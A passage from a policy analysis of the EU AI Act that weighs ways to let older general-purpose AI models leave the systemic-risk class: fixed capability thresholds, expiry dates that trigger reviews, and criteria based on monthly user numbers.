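The Commission could instead test what a model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* for the same collection. A lobbying paper in the German Bundestag's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, also calls for a capability-based option alongside compute. For ageing models, the important choice would be whether the threshold rises with the frontier or stays at a fixed level of dangerous capability. With a fixed threshold, an old model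 would stay in the systemic-risk class as long as it could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack.

The lobbying paper concedes the main objection, which resembles the AI Office's concern that the best models soon become too capable for existing benchmarks and that developers keep replacing those benchmarks.

Test saturation matters less for old models than for new ones, because a test that no longer separates the top ten models can still show that a model from three years ago falls far below a fixed level. The more serious problem is that better tools can raise an old model's score after it has left the systemic-risk class. The Commission would need a safety margin, or the power to order another test when tools improve substantially.

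#### An expiry date

A simpler rule would end the extra duties a fixed time after release, perhaps two or three years, unless the Commission extended them. Companies could plan for that date, and nobody would have to rank models against each other. The JRC study on compute considers adding a similar condition based on a model's development date, but its purpose would be to keep old systems from entering the class if more efficient training forced the Commission to lower the threshold.

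Age is a poor measure of risk, however. An expiry date would end the duties for a popular or easily misused model just as soon as for one that hardly anyone used. Providers might also keep a model unchanged on the market while they waited for its duties to end. The date could instead trigger a review. The provider would report how many people still use the model, what has gone wrong and how it compares with freely available alternatives, and the duties would continue until the Commission decided. Providers of notified models currently lack an opportunity to leave the systemic-risk class. Reviews would give them one, but would also create more work for the Commission.

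#### Duties that depend on use

Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model to many people report its monthly number of users. The Commission would add up the figures from all companies offering the model and consider wide use when deciding whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. They think a suitable trigger might be in the millions, far above the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. The status would need to be reassessed regularly, perhaps monthly, so that a model could leave the class as its users moved on. This would suit a model like GPT-4o, which was still widely used after it lost its technical lead.

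Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that a criterion based only on reach would bring in less capable models and more providers, and could distract the Commission from the risks that some people consider most critical. The Commission would also need staff who understand social harms such as bias as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They propose using reach as one criterion among several and setting the trigger high enough to catch only the most popular models. Most companies already count their users, so reporting the numbers should be a small burden, but the study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

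Low user numbers would be a bad reason to release a model from the duties that deal with deliberate misuse, because a single group of hackers can do serious damage with a model that almost everyone else has abandoned. User counts also leave out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so an old open-weight model could appear unused when it is not. User numbers would be more relevant to the duties that protect ordinary users, such as monitoring for harmful behaviour.
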